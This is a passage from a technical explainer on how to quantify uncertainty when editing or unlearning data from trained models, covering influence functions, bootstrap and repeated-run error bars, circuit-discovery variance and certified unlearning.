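| Curvature for a Newton step | Remaining data | Old |
| Gradients and curvature for the variance | Remaining data | Edited |

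The last row is easy to get wrong because the old model's standard errors are often available and look usable, but they apply to a different data set and fit.

### A worked example with a mean

Suppose a model estimates a mean from 100 rows. An editor removes ten rows whose average is 5 above the overall average, and the remaining 90 have a standard deviation of 2. The first-order estimate of the change in the mean is −0.1 × 5 = −0.500. The true change is −0.5/0.9, or about −0.556, because the remaining total is divided by 90 instead of 100, so the approximation error is about 0.056.

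The sandwich formula gives a standard error of 2/√90 = 0.211, so the approximation error of 0.056 is about a quarter of a standard error. A 95% interval centred on the first-order estimate still has about 94% coverage. With 10,000 rows in the same proportions, the standard error falls to 0.0211 but the approximation error stays at 0.056, or 2.6 standard errors. The 95% interval for the change, −0.541 to −0.459, excludes the retrained value, and intervals built this way cover the population mean about 25% of the time. The interval begins to exclude the retrained value at roughly 5,500 rows.

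Using the wrong inputs for the variance causes a smaller error here. Computing the remaining rows' gradients at the old mean gives a standard error of 0.219 instead of 0.211. If the removed rows also had a standard deviation of 2, the old model's standard error would be 0.260, nearly a quarter too large. The old standard error could also be too small, for instance if the removed rows had unusually little noise.

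As in the clinic example, a Newton step that uses the remaining data's curvature removes the approximation error, giving −0.556. This step is exact for any linear model with squared loss, because the curvature doesn't depend on θ.

When the loss's curvature changes with the parameters, a single step can fall well short. Suppose the clinic predicts whether patients keep their appointments, using one parameter on the log-odds scale. Of 100 patients, 90 did. If eight of the ten who didn't are removed, a retrained model would predict 90/92, or 97.8%. The first-order edit gives 95.2%, and a Newton step gives only 95.6%, because both use the curvature at the old prediction of 90%. Two more Newton steps, each with the gradient and curvature recomputed, give 97.3% and then 97.8%.

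An editor with access to the remaining records can check the edit without retraining. The gradients of those records sum to zero at the exact retrained parameters, so the editor can compute the sum at the edited parameters and multiply it by the inverse curvature to estimate how far the edit still is from the retrained model. If that distance is not small relative to the standard error, the interval is centred in the wrong place and the editor should take another step.

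### When the first-order estimate is provably close

Giordano and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between the first-order estimate and exact refitting. They assume the following:

- Each record's gradient changes smoothly with θ.
- The average curvature over the original data is invertible at every θ under consideration, and the size of its inverse never exceeds a constant C.
- The squared gradients and squared curvatures have bounded averages over the records.
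- Near the old parameters, the records' curvatures change at a rate of at most L.
- The weights have a bounded average square, which always holds for removal because every weight is 0 or 1.

The third condition is weaker than the limit on every gradient that earlier theory typically required. That limit rules out squared loss with normally distributed data, because the largest gradient keeps growing as the sample grows, even though the average of the squared gradients converges.

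The bound depends on δ, the most that the removal changes the average gradient or the average curvature at any θ under consideration. With D parameters and removal weights, if δ is below a threshold set by the other constants, the distance is at most

2C² (1 + D L C) δ²

The square matters most, because halving the forget set's effect on the average gradient and curvature cuts the bound to a quarter. When an editor removes a fixed number of records from larger and larger data sets, the bound shrinks at least as fast as 1/N while the standard error shrinks only as 1/√N, so the first-order estimate is safe. When the editor removes a fixed share of the data, δ doesn't shrink at all, which caused the problem with 10,000 rows. Removing ten rows with the same average, instead of 1,000, would have left an error of about 0.0003 standard errors.

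The theorem concerns only approximation error, not the population. In principle an editor can compute its constants from the data, but the result can depend on trivial choices such as the units. In the mean example, δ is at least 0.556 in the original units, above the threshold of 0.5, so the theorem gives no bound. Dividing all the data by about 5.6 first lowers δ to 0.1, and the theorem then gives a bound of 0.11 in the original units, twice the actual error. This happens because δ compares a gradient, which has units, with a curvature, which here has none.

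*A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Jordan and Broderick, 2019) adds further terms of the Taylor series. The first-order estimate ignores the loss of the removed records' curvature and the change in the remaining records' curvature as the parameters move. The second-order term corrects for both effects. The Newton step handles the first exactly but not the second. In the mean example, only the first effect occurs, and each extra term cuts the error by a factor of ten.

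| Method | Estimated change | Error in standard errors, 100 rows | Error in standard errors, 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | −0.5000 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| Second order | −0.5500 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Third order | −0.5550 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Newton step, remaining curvature | −0.5556 | 0 | 0 |

In general, the series up to order k has an error proportional to δ^(k + 1). The proof requires k + 1 continuous derivatives of each record's gradient, limits on the size of their averages, and a removal small enough that the curvature stays positive everywhere between the old and new weights. All orders use the same inverse of H, and software can compute the extra terms without storing huge arrays of derivatives. However, the constants in the bound can grow quickly with the number of parameters, so the bound may be useless for a large model even where the approximation is good.

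### Curvature in neural networks

Neural networks violate the second condition above. Their loss usually has flat directions, where the curvature is zero or nearly zero, so H has no usable inverse. A common remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction before inverting H.

Damping biases both the edit and its standard error towards zero. In the mean example, where the average curvature is 1, damping of 0.1 would change the first-order edit from −0.500 to −0.455 and the standard error from 0.211 to 0.192. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, the same damping would shrink both about a hundredfold. An interval computed this way can be very narrow simply because the damping was large. The exception is damping that matches a penalty on large weights used in training, because the penalty's curvature belongs in H. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec,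 Reid and colleagues, 2025) sets its damping to match this penalty exactly.

Larger networks also need an approximate H, and a popular choice is EK-FAC, which stores each layer's curvature in compressed form. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that such approximations often rank records well but get the size of the predicted change wrong by a large factor. They correct for this by multiplying some test vectors by the true curvature, then by the approximate inverse, and finding the single factor that best recovers the original vectors. This requires no retraining, though it improved their scores only slightly. A scale error is tolerable when an editor only wants to find the most influential records, but it invalidates an interval, since influence values that are three times too small give a variance nine times too small.

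Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, observe that the classical formula ignores training order, so it gives two identical records the same influence even if one appeared at the start of training and the other at the end. They estimate the effect of skipping a record at the step where it was used, with the rest of the run unchanged. In a 410-million-parameter language model, average influence was high very briefly at the start, then low for a long period before rising again. Their method suits questions about how a particular training run produced its model. It is less suited to deletion requests, which usually call for a comparison with a retrained model, because the order in which that model would have seen the data is unknown.

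### What an influence estimate predicts

The derivation above assumed that training finds the minimum, but a network has many minima. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that the formula can still apply by comparing it with unrolled differentiation, which follows a training run step by step and tracks how each update would respond if one record counted for slightly less. They prove that if the run settles at a local minimum, with suitably shrinking steps and some technical conditions, this response converges to the influence function plus a component along the flat directions. The influence function therefore predicts how the minimum found by that run will shift. On a small network that predicts concrete strength, the two methods' predictions had a correlation of about 90% late in training.

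A retrained network may reach a different minimum, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training as a draw from a distribution of models. Shifting many trained networks by their influence estimates gives an approximate sample of retrained networks. The aim is to match their distribution rather than any single network.

In their leave-one-out experiment, they removed single records from the concrete data and compared the predicted output on one query with the output of networks retrained without the record. For individual runs, the correlation was close to zero. When they averaged both the predictions and the retrained outputs over hundreds of random seeds, it approached 90%. Removing one record shifted the output predictably, but by far less than the output varied between runs.

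This partly explains an older dispute. Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in 2020 that influence functions are fragile in deep networks and predict leave-one-out retraining poorly. In 2022 Bae and colleagues suggested that the estimates approximate something other than retraining. According to Mlodozeniec and colleagues, even a good method should show a low correlation when the training noise is large. Their leave-one-out evidence comes from one small network, so it doesn't establish that noise caused every earlier failure.

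Suppose, as an invented example, that the probability a network gives to some answer varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and that removing the forget set lowers the average by 1 point. Even if the influence estimate of that 1-point drop is exact, the edited network keeps the random deviation from its own training run, so it would typically differ from a freshly retrained network by about 4 points. The sandwich standard error includes none of this variation, because it describes sampling error at a single minimum.

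Removing data can also change how much retrained models vary from run to run. In a small regression with one input, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found the training point whose removal moved the average prediction the most. Removing a neighbouring point moved the average only modestly but made the retrained models disagree sharply. A method that estimates only the average shift would rank the second point as less important.

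They measured how often such disagreements occur on two small networks, one for the concrete data and one for handwritten digits. They drew 20 random subsets of each data set, each with 10% of the records removed, and trained 50 networks on each subset and 50 on the full data. They then ranked the subsets separately by the shift in the average output, the change in the output's variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one whole distribution must move to become the other.

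| Network | Ranking compared with the average shift | Overlap in the top 10% | Total places moved (maximum 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Wasserstein distance | 47% | 27.4 |
| Concrete | Change in variance | 8% | 129.7 |
| Digits | Wasserstein distance | 54% | 32.2 |
| Digits | Change in variance | 11% | 106.3 |

Two random rankings of 20 subsets would overlap by 10% on average and differ by a total of 133 places. The researchers therefore learned almost nothing about which removals change the variance from knowing which ones shift the average. Noise probably explains part of this. With 50 runs, an estimated variance has a standard error of about 20% of its value, and the variances for random subsets of the same size may not differ by much more than that. There seems to be some signal, since unrolled differentiation predicted the changes in variance with some success. The researchers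 had no such success with any form of influence functions they tried. Someone who used them to edit a model would have no reliable warning that a removal had made the retrained reference less stable.

### Influence as a hypothesis test

*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) builds training noise into the definition of influence. In its example, deleting either of two suspect records raises accuracy by 0.1 points on average. Deleting the first has this effect in every run, while deleting the second raises accuracy by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. The first deletion is therefore better for someone who will retrain once, and the second for someone who will train many models and keep the best.

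They therefore ask how easily an observer could tell, from a measurement such as the loss on a test question, whether a model had trained on the records. Their score, μ, is the number of standard deviations between two bell curves that would be equally hard to tell apart. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the removal 26% of the time at μ = 1 and 84% of the time at μ = 2.64.

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of retrainings with and without the records. The f-INE algorithm instead uses checkpoints from one training run. At each checkpoint, it measures how closely the gradient of a test question aligns with the average gradient of a random batch, once with the suspect records added to the batch and once without. It treats the two series of measurements as samples from two distributions and computes μ from their overlap.

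They tested f-INE on Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B by adding 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to a clean set of training instructions. After fine-tuning, the model's negative answers rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion. They compared f-INE with LESS, which averages the gradient similarities, over three training runs with different seeds. The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained over 60% of the biased instructions about Biden, against 44% for LESS. Relative to their average size, f-INE's scores varied 64% less between the three runs than LESS's did.

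f-INE's gain over LESS came from using more than averages. One subtly biased story about Biden's childhood scored 2.64 with f-INE and 0.04 with LESS, because the story's effect showed up at only some of the checkpoints. But on the simpler task of finding mislabelled digits, f-INE did practically no better than a different method that, like LESS, uses averages.

μ supports less confidence than its definition suggests. Each checkpoint in a run depends on earlier ones, so the checkpoints are not independent samples of what another run would do. The algorithm subtracts an auxiliary model's values to reduce this dependence, but this does not substitute for multiple runs. It also tries every threshold for separating the two series and reports the largest score. If 1 of 100 values in one series and 4 of 100 in the other lie above some threshold, which can easily happen by chance, the score is at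 least 0.58. A user would need to know what scores harmless records get before interpreting a score of that size.

The 64% figure also needs some caution, because it divides the spread across three runs by the absolute value of the average score. This ratio becomes huge for any record whose average is near zero, as LESS's scores may often be. f-INE is best seen as a way to choose a forget set, because it doesn't estimate the parameters or outputs after removal.

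### A score that measures sensitivity

Squared gradients also appear in a score that sounds like a measure of uncertainty but cannot produce an interval. Becker and Liebig (2022), in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, wanted to judge unlearning without retraining or attacking the model. For each forgotten record, they take the gradient of the log-probability that the edited model gives to the correct label. They square its entries, add them up, and average over the forget set:

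i = average over the forget set of the sum of squared gradient entries

score = 1/i

The quantity i approximates the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of the Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of how much data reveal about parameters. A lower score is supposed to mean better forgetting. The score is provably at most 1 divided by the squared length of the average gradient. This bound takes less computation than the score because it needs only one gradient for the whole forget set.

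For a one-parameter classifier on the log-odds scale, the score falls as the model gives the correct label less probability. At a probability of 99%, the squared gradient is 0.01² and the score is 10,000. At 50% the score is 4, and at 1% it is about 1. The score is therefore lowest, and best, when the model is confidently wrong about every forgotten record. But a retrained model would often still get many of them right by generalising from similar records.

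Becker and Liebig tested the score on 40 small image classifiers, half trained on handwritten digits and half on photographs. They removed between 1% and 100% of one class by retraining, by adding noise to the parameters, or by amnesiac unlearning, which subtracts every training update that involved a forgotten record. They rejected both of their hypotheses, that forgetting always lowers the score and that a lower score always means less success for an attacker trying to work out which records were in the training data.

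Amnesiac unlearning was the reason, because as it removed more digits, the score rose while the attacks became less successful. The method had pushed the networks back towards their untrained state. Once it had removed at least a tenth of the class, they classified only 11% to 19% of the remaining digits correctly. For a single forgotten record, the scores of the original networks ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 10¹³, so a comparison based on one person's record would mean very little.

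They interpret i both as the information that the parameters carry about the data and as uncertainty about the parameters. These normally move in opposite directions, since more Fisher information means a smaller variance. i measures how sharply the model's fit to the forget set would change if its parameters moved, but not how far they are likely to move. The sandwich formula estimates that from the curvature and the gradients of the remaining data, neither of which enters i.

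The score can even change when the model's behaviour doesn't. The earlier model, whose output is a × b × x, gives the same outputs with a = 1,000 and b = 0.001 as with a = b = 1, but the sum of squared gradients is 500,000 times larger, so the score is 500,000 times lower. Someone could pass a test based on this score by rescaling two weights, without making the model forget anything.

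## Measuring spread by bootstrap and repeated runs

The sandwich formula estimates sampling error from a single fit and assumes that the result responds almost linearly to each record. The bootstrap drops this assumption. It treats the data set as a stand-in for the population, draws new data sets from it with replacement, repeats the calculation on each, and measures how much the results vary.

### The procedure for an edited model

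1. Draw a new set of remaining data with replacement, the same size as the original set. Keep the forget set as it is if it comes from a particular deletion request. Redraw it too if it is itself a sample, such as records from a faulty clock.
2. Train a model from scratch on the new remaining data plus the forget set, with a new random seed.
3. Apply the edit. Repeat every choice that depends on the data, such as tuning the edit's strength or picking the layer to change.
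4. Record the quantity of interest, such as a coefficient or the leak rate on a list of prompts.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times.
6. Take the standard deviation of the results as the standard error. For a 95% interval, take the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

About 50 bootstrap repeats are enough to estimate the standard error to within roughly 10%. A 95% interval needs about 1,000, because even then only 25 results lie beyond each end. A redrawn data set contains only about 63% of the distinct original records, so a large network trained on it may perform worse than one trained on the original data.

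For a neural network, the quantity in step 4 should be an output rather than a weight. *Twin-Boot* (2025) points out that the distance between the weights of separately trained networks can be a meaningless measure of uncertainty.

The spread doesn't include an error that every repeat shares. Suppose the clinic bootstraps its fast edit, which used the curvature from all 100 records. The results vary around 50.2 minutes with a standard deviation of 1.25, almost the same as after retraining. But each result is about 0.2 minutes higher than retraining on the same redrawn records would give. To detect this error, the clinic would have to train a second model on each redrawn set of remaining data and record the difference, which doubles the number of training runs.

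### What each kind of repetition measures

The full procedure varies the training data and the seed together. Researchers more often vary one thing at a time, so what their error bars measure depends on which thing they varied.

| What varies | What the spread measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sampling error, mixed with training randomness if the seed also changes | Approximation error |
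| Training seed | Dependence on the starting weights and data order | Sampling error |
| The edit's own inputs, their order or its seed | Stability of the edit when it starts from one trained model | Sampling error in the original training, and training randomness |
| Test prompts | Precision of the score for one fixed model | Everything about how the model came to be |

The edit's own inputs include the subsample in ULS, the prompt pairs behind a steering vector and the order of several factual edits.

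Whether to repeat the whole pipeline or only redraw the prompts depends on what the provider wants to know. A provider that has one edited model ready to release, and wants to know how often that model leaks, only needs to redraw the prompts. It has to repeat training and editing if it wants to know how well the method works in general, or what will happen at the next deletion request.

Varying the seed alone can capture much of the spread. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that training variability is often larger than the variability due to the data. Checking whether this holds for a given model requires redrawing its data at least a few times.

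Repeating only the edit takes little compute, but it gives a deterministic editor such as the image-unlearning method SSD a standard error of zero, however much its results vary between training runs. SSD shrinks parameters that matter much more for the forget set than for the remaining data, measuring importance by squared gradients. Its original code averaged the gradients within each batch before squaring them, so repeated edits could differ depending on which records shared a batch. Lanyon and colleagues corrected this, which eliminated the spread between repeated edits. With the corrected code, the variance between training runs was 455 for accuracy on a forgotten class, compared with only about 0.1 with the original. They had not retuned SSD's settings after the correction, so a well-tuned version might vary less.

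When both training and editing are random, the most efficient number of edits per trained model is

√((edit variance / training variance) × (cost of training / cost of editing))

For UNSIR, another image-unlearning method, this came to about three. An interval two percentage points wide would still need 184 trained models on average, and 1,749 for the corrected SSD. When Lanyon and colleagues removed a subclass by training on random labels, however, the variance between edits was six times the variance between training runs.

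Repeated training is more practical for a language model if only the fine-tuning is repeated. Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, in roughly ten minutes per run. Over five runs, the two scores for gradient ascent, a simple unlearning method, covered nearly the whole possible range. However, one score is a p-value from a comparison with a retrained model, and p-values scatter widely between 0 and 1 even when unlearning is perfect. The spread in the other score, which measures general ability, is better evidence of instability. All five runs started from the same pre-trained model, so the spread doesn't include randomness from pre-training.

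### An example with three runs

Suppose a provider trains and unlearns three models from scratch and tests each on 2,100 fresh prompts. The average leak rate is 30%. Leak rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the choice of prompts adds a standard error of 0.01 to each run's score. Then

standard deviation of one run's score = √(0.05² + 0.01²) = 0.051

standard error of the mean = 0.051/√3 = 0.029

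Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the 95% interval has to be wider. With two degrees of freedom (the number of runs minus one), it extends 4.30 standard errors either side of the mean instead of 1.96. That is about 13 percentage points here, so the method's average leak rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 43%.

If the provider had trained one model and redrawn only its prompts, it would have found a standard error near 0.01 and reported an interval of about ±0.02. That interval is correct for that one model, but intervals built this way would contain the method's average leak rate only about 30% of the time. With three runs, unlimited prompts would shrink the interval's half-width only from 0.127 to 0.124, whereas ten runs would reduce it to 0.036. A fourth run's score is even more uncertain, with a 95% range of 30% plus or minus 25 points.

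Bootstrapping the three scores gives a 95% interval that is too narrow. A resample has a 1/27 (3.7%) chance of containing only the lowest score, and the same chance of containing only the highest. Both chances exceed the 2.5% cut-off at each end, so the percentile interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. If each score is equally likely to fall above or below the true average, all three fall on the same side a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true average only 75% of the time.

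### Redrawing related prompts in groups

The standard error of 0.01 is correct only if the 2,100 prompts are unrelated. Suppose they were instead 20 wordings of a question about each of 105 people, and the model leaked a person's address under either every wording or none. The test would then contain only 105 independent observations, and the standard error would be 0.045. A bootstrap that redraws individual prompts would still give 0.01. The bootstrap should instead draw 105 people with replacement and include all 20 prompts for each person drawn.

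*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares standard errors that account for groups of related questions with standard errors that ignore them. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the grouped standard error was 1.34 points and the ungrouped one was 0.44, so the test was about as informative as 1,030 unrelated questions. Grouping nearly doubled the standard error on a mathematics test that repeats the same 250 questions in ten languages, but added only 10% on another reading test. For a simple average, Miller gives a formula that makes the bootstrap unnecessary. The bootstrap is more useful for complicated scores, and the software library *evalci* (2026) implements it by resampling whole groups.

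Several sampled answers to the same prompt also form a group. Averaging them reduces the noise from text generation but not the noise from the choice of prompts. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer varies uniformly from 0 to 1 across questions, sampling two answers per question cuts the variance by a third compared with one, and sampling unlimited answers would cut it by two thirds.

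A bootstrap estimate of how much an edit changed a score should use the same resampled prompts for the original and edited models. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts, the variance of the estimated change is one tenth of what it would be with separate prompts for each model.

Grouping questions does not make the intervals from a small test reliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on the normal distribution when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, and shows that they can also fail for grouped questions. The bootstrap is unreliable with ten people, much as it is with three runs. It fails completely when a test finds no leaks, because every resample also contains no leaks and the interval has zero width.

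### The cost, and some cheaper versions

A bootstrap with 1,000 repeats requires 1,000 full training runs and 1,000 edits. If each training run takes ten minutes, the training alone would occupy one machine for about a week. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2023) notes that averaging over several seeds within each repeat multiplies the computation further.

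A provider with enough compute to run the full bootstrap for every deletion request would do better to retrain once instead of editing the model. The bootstrap makes more sense as a one-off test of a method that will then serve many requests. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, add that using one test to cover many requests requires strong evidence that the method will behave similarly on new forget sets.

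**Linearised weights.** Drawing records with replacement is the same as giving each record a random weight, equal to the number of times it appears. An editor can therefore replace each refit with the influence-function approximation

new result ≈ edited − H⁻¹ × (sum of (wᵢ − 1) gᵢ)

where the sum runs over the remaining data and both H and the gradients come from the edited model. This requires one matrix inversion and no retraining. But the weights have an average of 1 and a variance of almost exactly 1, so the variance of these results is the sandwich variance again. As Giordano and colleagues point out, the first-order version is equivalent to the ordinary normal approximation. It saves time compared with refitting but gives no new information about the standard error. Their higher-order series could recover some of the bootstrap's extra accuracy, such as its ability to capture a lopsided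 distribution.

Like any use of influence functions, this approximation requires a smooth loss, an invertible H and a model trained to an actual minimum. When Giordano and colleagues applied it to gene-expression data, common optimisers often stopped where the gradient was still fairly large, and the approximation then worked poorly, so they had to switch to a better optimiser. Computing H also took about 360 seconds, compared with 42 for the original fit, so the approximation saved time only when it replaced many refits.

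The clinic's appointments model shows how linearised and exact results can differ. After the removal, 90 of the 92 remaining patients had kept their appointments. About 13% of bootstrap data sets include neither of the two patients who missed theirs, which makes the refitted log-odds infinite. The full bootstrap gives an interval of 94.6% to 100% for the attendance rate, while the linearised version gives 91.7% to 99.5%. The full bootstrap interval is less sensible here, because two missed appointments are not enough evidence to rule out a rate of 93% or to conclude that nobody will miss one.

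An editor can bootstrap just the final layer of a network, and each refit may then take only seconds. This treats the internal features as fixed, as ULS does when it edits a final layer. The intervals will usually be too narrow if those features would change with other data, another seed or no forget set. To test this, the editor can compare the spread across a handful of full training runs with the spread from refitting the last layer alone. The two should be close if the features are stable.

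**Training on separate shards.** Splitting the data into K separate shards and training one model on each takes about as much computation as training once on everything. The standard deviation between the K results, divided by √K, estimates the standard error of their average. With ten shards of nine remaining patients each, the clinic's shard averages would have a standard deviation of 12/√9 = 4 minutes, and 4/√10 gives 1.26 again. This works for the clinic because the average of the shard results equals the result from all the data. A network trained on a tenth of the data is likely to be worse as well as noisier, and averaging can't remove errors that all ten networks share. The method also assumes that the shards are independent, so each person's records must stay in one shard.

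Another advantage of shards is that deleting a record affects only the models trained on it. *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) uses a related design, which divides a bootstrap sample into parts, trains a model on each and averages the parameters. It does this to reduce the computation needed for deletion, and doesn't use the spread between parts to measure uncertainty.

### Published bootstraps of unlearning

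A literature search in December 2026 found no published study that redraws the training data and then repeats both training and unlearning. The nearest equivalent is by Xie and colleagues, who tested ULS on 1,000 simulated data sets. They knew the population and could draw fresh data from it, whereas a bootstrap can only resample the observed data.

The search did find papers that bootstrap other quantities. *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning in language models, draws 9,999 resamples of scores that measure how closely a model's output matches a reference text. This captures uncertainty over test items and involves no new training or unlearning. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) picks deletion requests at random from the training set and reports bootstrap intervals from 2,000 or 10,000 resamples.

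Triantafillou and colleagues came closest to bootstrapping the whole pipeline. They analysed a competition in which nearly 1,200 teams tried to make an age-guessing model forget some of the people in its training photographs. The score depends on how well an observer can tell unlearned models from retrained ones by their outputs on each forgotten photograph. Their most rigorous design compares 1,024 fresh models of each kind and repeats this 20 times, which takes 20,480 of each. To reduce that number, they built a pool of 8,192 triplets, each with an original, an unlearned and a retrained model, and drew 1,024 triplets with replacement 20 times. This approximated the full design decently with 60% fewer models. Smaller pools gave worse approximations, and drawing more often from the same pool didn't help.

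The training photographs stayed the same throughout, so the spread reflects random seeds, not sampling error. Triantafillou and colleagues also tried starting every unlearning run from one original model, as the competition had done. The entry with the least randomness of its own scored too low under this design, perhaps because edits of a single model cannot reproduce the variety of retrained models. A near-deterministic editing method can therefore look too stable when researchers compare its accuracy across repeats, and too easy to distinguish from retraining when they compare distributions.

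### Resampling the choice of where to intervene

Some edits begin with a search for the part of the model to change, for example by circuit discovery. A circuit is a small set of a model's internal connections that appears to produce a behaviour, such as choosing a plural verb after a plural noun. For each connection, researchers estimate how much the output would change if that connection carried the signal from an altered prompt. They average this estimate over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest effects. A different sample of prompts may therefore yield a different circuit, which would lead to a different edit.

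In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this spread on GPT-2 small and two Llama models with one billion parameters each. For each of three simple language tasks, they drew 100 bootstrap data sets and reran the whole circuit search on each. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

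| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Circuit's disagreement with the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling of the prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New data sets from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two equal-sized circuits with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. The low bootstrap figure is puzzling, because an average over bootstrap prompts should vary about as much as an average over new prompts if the data sets are the same size. The rows may differ in more than the resampling method. For instance, the paraphrasing figure leaves out the verb task.

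Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap data sets. This threshold is much stricter for small circuits. Some of theirs had only six connections, and replacing one lowers the index to 5/7, or 0.71. The choice of method mattered even more than the choice of prompts. On one task, changing how the search combined and replaced signals cut the overlap with a typical circuit to 0.086.

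Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, published in June 2026, separate three kinds of variation:

- Resampling variance is the change in the circuit when new prompts come from the same distribution.
- Rephrasing variance is the change in the circuit when the same task comes in different words.
- Sample-wise variance is the change in one circuit's quality score from prompt to prompt.

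One test of resampling variance took four subsets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, without replacement, and compared the resulting circuits in all six pairs. CEAP, a new search method, gave overlaps at least as high as the standard method's. It follows each internal signal in small steps as the prompt changes, and weights each step by how far the signal moved. The six overlaps come from only four circuits, so their standard deviation isn't a reliable error bar for the average.

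Wu and colleagues consider sample-wise variance mostly harmless. Their quality score divides the gap between the circuit's effect and the full model's effect by the full model's effect, so a small gap can still give a poor score when the full model's effect is small. If the full model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the gap is only 0.2 but the score is 20. If the full model's effect is 0.8 and the circuit's is 0.5, the gap is 0.3 but the score is much better, at 0.375.

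Rephrasing is the more serious problem for anyone planning an edit. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual prompts in the verb task fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. The index of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts seems to contradict this, but Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole data sets, which can hide differences between templates, and didn't test paraphrasing on the verb task.

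An editor who chooses a location by search should repeat the search inside every bootstrap repeat and resample the prompts by template. The measured spread will still cover only the templates in the sample. Wu and colleagues used one prompt to find a circuit, then intervened on it to encourage plural verbs. In one test on a different prompt, the intervention made the model favour singular verbs.

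## Formal certificates for removed data and for patched inputs

The bootstrap measures how an edit behaves across completed runs. A formal certificate replaces those runs with a proof, so it can cover observers and inputs that nobody has tested. For unlearning, the proof bounds how well anyone could distinguish the edited model from one trained without the forget set. For patching, it shows that a network gives an acceptable output for every input in a region.

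### What an unlearning certificate promises

Take any set S of possible models, such as all those that predict one patient's wait suspiciously well. An unlearning procedure is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every such S,

P(edited model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(reference model is in S) + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two models exchanged. The probabilities come from the random steps inside the procedures, while both data sets stay fixed.

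In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) allow any reference model that could be produced without access to the forget set. They mostly use a model that is retrained and then run through the unlearning procedure with an empty forget set. This reference includes the procedure's noise, so a certified model can be much less accurate than an ordinary retrained one.

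*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) expresses such definitions as a test in which an observer must decide whether a model came from the edit or from the reference procedure. If the observer wrongly flags a fraction α of the reference models as edited, the certificate limits the fraction of edited models correctly flagged to e^ε α + δ. With ε = 0.5 and a 5% false-alarm rate, nobody can detect the edit more than about 8.2% of the time, compared with 5% for an observer who flags models at random. The limit rises to 13.6% at ε = 1 and about 95% at ε = 3, where the certificate means very little.

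These limits apply even to observers with unlimited computing power who know every record in both data sets. They cover only the released model, so they offer no protection if someone downloaded the original model before the deletion request.

### Hiding the error of a Newton step

A deterministic edit cannot meet this definition unless it reproduces the retrained parameters exactly, and the clinic's fast edit misses them by 0.2 minutes. Pandey and colleagues analyse a remedy that Sekhari and colleagues suggested in 2021:

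1. Take a Newton step from the old parameters, using the gradient and curvature of the remaining data.
2. Find a number r that the distance between the result and the retrained parameters cannot exceed.
3. Add independent Gaussian noise to every parameter.

For ε below 1, a sufficient standard deviation for the noise is

σ = r × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With r = 0.001, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the square root is 4.84 and σ is about 0.0097. The noise is nearly ten times the error it hides, because a shift is hard to notice only when it is small relative to the noise.

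This noise widens any confidence interval for the released parameters. Suppose a coefficient has a sampling standard error of 0.0075, as in the ULS simulation. The noise is independent of the data, so the variances add:

√(0.0075² + 0.0097²) = 0.0123

The 95% interval must extend 0.024 on either side of the estimate instead of 0.015. If the provider kept the narrower interval, its coverage would be only about 77%. Collecting more data would not restore the original precision unless it also reduced r, because the noise alone exceeds 0.0075.

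Certification can also require a lot of noise even when the error is small relative to the standard error. Hiding the clinic's 0.2-minute error at the same ε and δ takes noise with a standard deviation of 1.94 minutes, which is more than the standard error of 1.26 minutes.

Step 2 is the hard part, because measuring the distance directly would require the retrained model. If the loss on the remaining data has a curvature of at least c in every direction, the distance is at most the length of that loss's gradient at the edited parameters, divided by c. The size of the noise should not depend on the request, since the noise could then reveal something about the forgotten records. A provider could instead fix r in advance and retrain whenever the computed bound exceeds it.

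### One Newton step or two

The number r limits the error across all parameters together, but the noise goes into each parameter separately, so a model with many parameters receives a lot of noise in total. Two papers from 2025 disagree about how many Newton steps are needed to keep such a model accurate. In May, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) found in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* that one step is not enough even for removing a single record, and that two are enough for small removals. In October, Pandey and colleagues, including three researchers from the earlier paper, found that one is enough. They attribute the disagreement to the definition of certification.

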